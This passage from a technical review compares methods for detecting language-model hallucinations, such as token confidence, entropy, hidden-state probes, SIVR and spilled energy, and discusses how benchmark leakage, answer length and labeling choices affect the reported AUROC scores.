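| HealthBench, 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

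On long answers, the linear probes scored above 0.85 and the LoRA probes above 0.89, while no uncertainty score exceeded 0.76. On trivia, entropy was competitive with the probes for the smaller model but not for the larger one, where its score fell by about 0.10 while the linear probe's rose. This is consistent with the share of high-belief errors growing with model size, though the 70B model's remaining errors may also be on harder questions.

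Besides having access to hidden states, the probes were trained on about 25,000 labeled answers, while the uncertainty scores involved no training. The researchers didn't train a classifier on token probabilities, so some of the probes' lead on long answers may come from training rather than from hidden states. HALT and LOS-Net, which learn from sequences of probabilities, would have been a fairer comparison.

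Even the best probe misses some hallucinations and raises some false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe caught 68% of the hallucinated entities in the 8B model's LongFact answers, compared with 36% for the best uncertainty score. The researchers also tried stopping a model and replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. When this reduced hallucinations by a meaningful amount, it also removed about half of the correct answers.

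### Why confidence works better on short answers

A trivia question usually has one right answer, so uncertainty at the answer's first token is mostly uncertainty about the fact. In a long answer, the model also has to choose what to mention. After "Early members of the group included", ten names might each have a probability of 0.1. If all ten are true, the model can't write a false name, yet the entropy is 2.3 nats. The entropy would be the same if nine of the names were false.

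This may also explain why semantic entropy didn't help on LongFact. It can group answers with the same meaning, such as "UK" and "Britain", but two different true names don't mean the same thing, so a free choice between them probably still raises the measured uncertainty. On math problems, where different solutions should lead to the same answer, semantic entropy clearly beat token entropy for both models.

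Long answers contain many kinds of detail, and some are harder to predict than others even when true. A page number in a citation is less predictable than the name of a capital city. A single confidence threshold for both will flag too many page numbers or miss false capitals. Later details can depend on earlier false ones, so the model may become confident about the title of a book by an author it invented. A probe can learn to adjust for some of these differences because the hidden state also reflects the kind of detail and its context.

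Long answers are harder for probes too. Linear probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than those trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than those trained on it.

A probe may detect something other than the writing model's own uncertainty. When the researchers ran LoRA probes on text from other models, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the probe's own model. The reading model did not generate that text, so its hidden states must reflect something about the text itself, such as whether a name fits what the model learned in training. Probes on larger models did better, as expected if knowledge of the subject matters. A larger model can therefore be used to check a smaller one's text, though this takes extra computation.

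### One number, but a learned one

A probe also reduces each hidden state to a single number, but the training data determine which number. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied how simply that number can be computed.

They gave three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ready-made responses, some sound and some hallucinated, from three datasets. They took the hidden state at the last token of each response and calculated the average for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of hidden states:

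δ = mean of hallucinated − mean of sound

The dot product of a hidden state and δ gives a score. The table shows how well this score and several classifiers separated the two groups, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the direction δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions | 0.928 |
| All directions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
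| All directions except δ | 0.499 |

The direction δ accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states, but it alone provides about three quarters of the best probe's advantage over guessing. Without δ, the classifier could do no better than chance.

The other directions are useless alone, but they add more than 0.1 to the AUROC of δ by removing noise. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. In sound responses both equal a random value n, and in hallucinated ones the first is n + 1 and the second is n. The group averages differ only in the first number, and variation in n partly hides that difference. The second number alone can't predict the label, but subtracting it from the first leaves 0 for sound responses and 1 for hallucinated ones. A trained probe finds combinations like this and still outputs a single number.

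The drop to 0.499 is largely expected, because removing δ makes the two averages equal and a linear classifier mostly relies on a difference in averages. A better test is whether a more flexible classifier can find anything else. Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same hidden states, and its AUROC differed from the linear probe's by at most 0.002.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, found the opposite. On entity labels like those in *Real-Time Detection*, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.953 on long answers, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. These results should be treated with caution because the AUROC and accuracy columns contain identical numbers, which is very unlikely for two different measures. The two studies also differ in that Liang and Wang scored individual tokens in text written by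 models, while Lee and colleagues scored complete ready-made responses.

Directions from different datasets were almost at right angles, so the direction isn't a universal sign of falsehood. In a small test on 817 answers written by Qwen2.5 7B, the direction learned from ready-made responses had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing. The ready-made responses also put confidence at a disadvantage, because the tested models hadn't written them. Entropy's average AUROC of only 0.529 on those responses therefore shows little about how well a model's confidence reveals errors in its own writing.

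### Variance across layers

Variance can also be useful inside the model. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, introduced SIVR, which measures how much a token's hidden state varies from one layer to the next. This is different from confidence variance, which compares the probabilities of different tokens. SIVR calculates three numbers for each token:

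- **Generalized variance** measures how widely the token's hidden states spread out across the layers, using the logarithm of a determinant.
- **Circular variance** measures how much their directions differ. It scales each layer's hidden state to length 1, averages them and subtracts the length of the average from 1. Two layers that point the same way give 0, two at right angles give 0.29, and two that point in opposite directions give 1.
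- **Token entropy** is the same measure that confidence detectors use.

In one example, a model writes that Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, is a city in Portugal. The generalized variance starts high, settles, and then jumps at "Portugal". Averaging over the sentence would largely hide the jump, so SIVR feeds the numbers for every token, in order, into a small transformer that scores the whole answer. The transformer also receives a compressed version of the hidden states.

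SIVR had an average AUROC of 0.795 across three models and factual, medical and mathematical tasks. The strongest competing method, which uses attention weights and token probabilities, reached 0.764, and plain entropy about 0.67. Srey and colleagues also tested the parts of SIVR separately on one of the models, Ministral 8B.

| Input for each token | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generalized and circular variance | 0.713 |
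| Both variances and token entropy | 0.763 |
| Full hidden state | 0.755 |
| Both variances, token entropy and compressed hidden states | 0.781 |

Three numbers per token did as well as thousands, but one of the three was entropy, which added 0.05. Srey and colleagues didn't test the sequence of token entropies alone, so it is unclear how much the variance across layers adds. Some of SIVR's lead over plain entropy could come from training a classifier on the whole sequence.

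SIVR also has no built-in rule that high variance means an error. An earlier method, Chain-of-Embeddings, applied a fixed rule to the size and angle of the changes between layers. Srey and colleagues found that the pattern for correct answers differed between models, so the rule worked in some cases and failed badly in others. A logistic regression they trained on the same two measurements did consistently better.

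The three numbers also transferred better to new datasets than full hidden states did. When Srey and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUROC with the three numbers fell by 0.12 on average, to 0.61. With full hidden states, it fell by 0.22, to 0.49.

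## Whether the lead of hidden states holds on new data

Hidden states have beaten token confidence in most comparisons so far, but researchers usually trained and tested their detectors on the same kind of data. On new datasets, Srey and colleagues' classifier on full hidden states did no better than guessing. A detector can also score well by learning a quirk of a benchmark, such as false answers being longer than true ones, but it will then fail on data without that quirk.

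### How a benchmark can give away the label

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) supply both a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt, instead of having the model write its own. A classifier can then get a high score from differences in wording, without detecting anything about the model's certainty.

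To measure this leak, they built a control that uses only the text, comparing answers by their words and giving rare words more weight. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, so they treat any detector that scores within 0.05 of the control as possibly relying on the same differences in wording. The printed formula compares the hallucinated answer with the correct one and gives a single number per question, so it is unclear how the control ranks the two answers.

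A more direct test used DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. On HaluEval's ready-made answers, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the same benchmark, the AUROC fell to 0.62. But the leak may not account for the whole drop. A model may have learned the facts that contradict a ready-made false answer, whereas its own errors are often about things it hasn't learned.

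### Variance and slope in a trained classifier

DRIFT-logp, a logistic classifier from the same study, comes closest to testing the claim about variance and decline. It uses the mean, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of a response's token log-probabilities. The table compares its AUROC with those of DRIFT, the mean log-probability alone, and SAPLMA, a linear probe on the last token's hidden state.

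| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| DRIFT-logp | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

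Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their conclusions mainly on RAGTruth and HaluBench, where the prompt doesn't contain the answers. DRIFT-logp did no better than guessing on RAGTruth. On HaluBench it beat the mean log-probability by 0.20 but only matched the text-only control, while both probes beat the control by 0.14.

The study reports no weights for the five statistics and no results with any of them removed, so it's unclear whether variance or slope contributed to the 0.76. Response length might have contributed, because the minimum, variance and slope all depend on it. A classifier that combines them could partly infer length, which it couldn't do from the mean alone. This could also help explain why DRIFT-logp beat the control on MedHallu, since a measure of shared words doesn't capture every difference between two texts.

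Another detector in the study measures how much the hidden states vary across ten answers to the same question, and treats high variance as a sign of hallucination. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.27, far below guessing. The model repeated popular myths consistently, so low variance was the sign of an error. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.73, but a user would have to know in advance that the errors were myths.

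The study's figures aren't entirely consistent. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results but 0.89 in a table of checks. Also, according to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the detector based on hidden-state variance scored 0.78 there and another scored 0.39. Small differences in the table above therefore deserve little weight.

### Near-perfect scores

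Some of the highest scores in the field also come from tests on ready-made answers. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed enough to fit on a consumer graphics card. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval's question-answering set.

Aiersilan didn't test a classifier on the text alone, so the study can't show whether the probes detected falsehood or differences in wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 0.98 is a reason to suspect that the probes detected wording, but they put both answers in the prompt, while Aiersilan's models read one answer at a time after a background passage.

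In Aiersilan's own results on the same questions, a measure of how widely the model's first layer spreads its attention had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. A first layer has done very little processing, so this measure probably reflects something simple, such as how many of the answer's words also appear in the passage. Word overlap can be a legitimate sign that a source supports an answer, but it wouldn't help when there is no source. On the three datasets without a passage, the best attention measure had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.77.

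The probes also scored 0.998 to 1.000 on 400 simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The statements come from only 78 facts, each with one true and one false version, so many of the statements must be repeats. A random split would put the same facts in the training and test data, and a probe could then do well partly by memorizing them.

The choice of setup can matter more than the choice of detector. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.54 on HaluEval in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, while Aiersilan's probes, which follow the same design, reached 0.998. The two studies used different models, prompts and samples, so a method's published AUROC is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

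Ready-made answers can also make confidence look worse than it is. In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) trained an ensemble on features of the hidden states at 32 layers and of the next-token probabilities. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.983 to 0.986 on HaluEval and TriviaQA, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for average token probability. They conclude that confidence is badly miscalibrated.

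Their data don't support that conclusion, because neither Mistral 7B nor Llama 2 7B wrote the answers. For TriviaQA, the true answers came from the answer key, and a small model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the false ones. Average probability therefore measured how well each model predicted text from other sources. Language models may assign higher probability to another model's text than to an answer key, which would favor the false answers and push the AUROC below 0.5.

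The same difference in authorship could help the ensemble, since it could learn to recognize Gemma's style. Alvi and colleagues didn't test for this, but one of their results suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. The AUROC on TriviaQA was still about 0.95 after Gemini 2.5 Flash translated all the answers into French. Translation by a single model would remove some differences in style, though not differences in length or detail.

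### New tasks

Some researchers test a detector on a task it wasn't trained on. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need training for each task and don't generalize across datasets. They propose a measure that needs no training, which they call spilled energy. It is the difference between two estimates of the same quantity, computed from the model's raw scores at two successive tokens. The estimates should match in theory, but the difference tends to be larger when the answer is wrong.

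According to The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate, they leave "spilled energy" in their own math*, spilled energy had an average AUROC of 0.775 for the chat version of Mistral, compared with 0.656 for trained classifiers and 0.634 for ordinary confidence. The classifiers fell close to chance on new datasets, so their average lead over confidence was 0.02, far less than the 0.13 that Lu and colleagues found within one dataset.

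Spilled energy shares some problems with token confidence. It can raise false alarms at punctuation and at the first word of a sentence. It works best when measured only at the words that give the answer, such as "Rome" in a sentence about Italy's capital. Those words are easy to find in the answer to a short factual question but much harder to find in a long report.

Confidence scores don't need training, but they don't transfer reliably either. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested several on Mistral 7B. The table shows the AUROC of three that are calculated from the model's output scores for the tokens it wrote.

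| Score | TriviaQA | Movies | Math | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the answer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Minimum over the answer | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Minimum over the exact answer tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The mean was best for film reviews and worse than guessing for math. Taking the minimum over only the exact answer tokens raised its AUROC by 0.30 on math but lowered it by 0.21 on film reviews. A score chosen for its results on one task could therefore lose as much AUROC on another as a probe does.

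### From English to Arabic

A change of language can remove the advantage of hidden states. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) had six models answer TruthfulQA in English and in Arabic translation, as well as HalluScore, a set of questions written for Arabic. They trained small neural networks on three groups of features: how much the hidden states change from layer to layer, how much the attention weights change, and statistics of the token probabilities. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

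| Change between training and testing | Hidden states | Attention | Probabilities | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Dataset, within Arabic | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Language | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Language and dataset | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

When the training and test data didn't differ, features from hidden states had an AUROC 0.06 higher than features from probabilities. When only the language changed, the hidden-state features did slightly worse. They did especially poorly for Silma, a model optimized for Arabic, with an AUROC of 0.32 after training on English and testing on Arabic. But these features only summarize the changes between layers, so a probe on the hidden states themselves might transfer better.

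Alansari and colleagues also plotted the probability features for hallucinated and sound answers. The models always chose the most probable token, and token confidence is that token's probability. The 25th percentile and the median of token confidence separated the two groups most consistently. Both tended to be lower in hallucinated answers, and the difference was generally larger on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA than on the English one. The 75th percentile was of little use because the most confident tokens were close to 1 in both groups.

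Other features, such as the average size of the change in confidence between neighboring tokens, worked better in English. This average ignores the direction of change, so it can't distinguish fluctuation from decline. Confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 score the same as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In English, hallucinated and sound answers differed noticeably on this feature for three of the six models, but on the Arabic translation they differed clearly for only one, Aya.

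An entropy-like feature calculated from the token confidences followed the same pattern, with visible differences for most models in English and heavy overlap in Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that Arabic's many word forms spread probability over more tokens even when the answer is right. The feature's formula, as printed, also gives higher values for longer answers. Ten tokens with a confidence of 0.9 each give 0.41, while a hundred give 2.06.

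On HalluScore, most of the features separated hallucinated from sound answers better, but these results rest on few sound answers. If 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinated, a detector that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 97.8%, the same as Phi-4-mini's. The AUROC would then be calculated with only nine sound answers.

Because confidence is generally lower in Arabic, a cut-off set on English answers would flag too many Arabic ones. For the cross-language tests, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features separately in each language so that they had the same distribution across languages. A developer could do the same but would first need to collect a batch of answers in the new language.

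### When labels depend on length

Labels can favor one detector over another if they depend on response length. Many studies label answers automatically by comparing them with a reference. Suppose the reference is "William Shakespeare" and a model answers "It was William Shakespeare who wrote the play". Two of the answer's eight words match, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and the overlap F1 is 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, a program would label this correct answer a hallucination but would accept "William Shakespeare" alone.

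A confidence score can depend on length too. If each token has a 2% chance of a sharp dip, at least one dip occurs in 6% of three-token answers and 45% of 30-token answers. Suppose all these answers are true, but the program labels the 30-token answers false. A detector that looks for a dip would then have an AUROC of about 0.70.

The same faulty labels could make variance look worse than it is. A single dip in confidence raises the variance of a long answer less than that of a short one, so a variance detector could rank long answers as less suspicious. Comparing a minimum with a variance on these labels would therefore partly measure how each responds to answer length.

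An earlier version of the method behind *CrossHallu* labeled answers with BLEURT, a program that scores how similar an answer is to the reference. Alansari and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o because BLEURT works poorly in Arabic and can reject valid paraphrases. GPT-4o's labels matched a human annotator's on 91% of 180 answers. The change removes much of the error caused by differences in wording, but the remaining labeling errors still limit how precisely anyone can compare detectors.

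### Probes on a separate model

The best recent evidence for hidden states comes from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a study with human labels, a large training set and a check on length. It used a separate model, the observer, to read the source document, the question and the finished response. It then averaged the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response and trained a logistic regression on these averages to predict whether the source supported the response.

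They trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested on 2,700 others. The AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same observers directly whether any part of the response lacked support gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, although a better prompt might have raised them.

Response length explained little of the larger observer's performance. Ranking responses by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, and the observer's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses of similar length. Which model wrote the response mattered more. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its test responses and Mistral 7B in 56%, so a probe can score higher by recognizing which kind of model wrote a text. The AUROC within each model's responses averaged 0.857.

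These results contradict Hussain and Kantarcioglu's view that RAGTruth is an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use hidden states. A likely reason is how little training data they used. They sampled 500 responses and kept a fifth for testing, which left about 400 to train DRIFT, a probe with 49,164 input features. One of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, trained on 15,090 responses without extra regularization, still memorized them, scoring 0.9995 on those responses and 0.801 on new ones. Compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers raised the score on new responses to 0.894.

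DRIFT-logp has only five inputs and should need much less data, so the small sample is less likely to explain its score of 0.52. That score may still understate how well confidence can predict hallucination. RAGTruth labels responses that other models wrote in 2023, so the probabilities from Llama 3.3 70B presumably weren't those of the models that wrote the responses. Perplexity reached 0.630 on RAGTruth in Shapiro and colleagues' tests, which also used an outside model.

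The observer probe also worked fairly well on text from new sources. Leaving one of the six writing models out of the training data changed the AUROC by about 0.02 at most. HALT's performance fell much more when Shapiro and colleagues switched the model that supplied its probabilities, but the tests aren't equivalent, because Rathmayr and colleagues kept the observer fixed. They expect that a probe trained on one observer wouldn't work on another.

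The probes transferred unevenly to new tasks. Without further training, they scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. The wording differences that Hussain and Kantarcioglu found in HaluEval may have raised the question scores. But the probes weren't trained on HaluEval, so they can't have learned its quirks directly, which makes these scores more convincing than a near-perfect score from a probe trained on it.

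The quality of the training labels mattered more than their quantity. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on at least 100,000 trivia-style answers, labeled by word overlap and without source documents. These probes reached 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. They also differed in other ways, including how the researchers compressed the observer, but the gap was still 0.08 to 0.21 after removing the largest of those differences.

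The probe can't warn a reader while the text is being written, because it averages over the finished response. Once the response exists, the probe takes 60 to 198 milliseconds. Nearly all of that time is spent running the observer over the text, and the final calculation takes less than half a millisecond. DRIFT-logp is therefore probably faster than SAPLMA in *PARALLAX* (2 milliseconds against 111) because of the software, rather than because hidden states are inherently slow to use.

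Rathmayr and colleagues didn't compare the probe with the token confidence of the models that wrote the responses, and for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 they had only the text. Needing only the text is also the probe's main practical advantage, because an observer can check responses from commercial models that don't return token probabilities.
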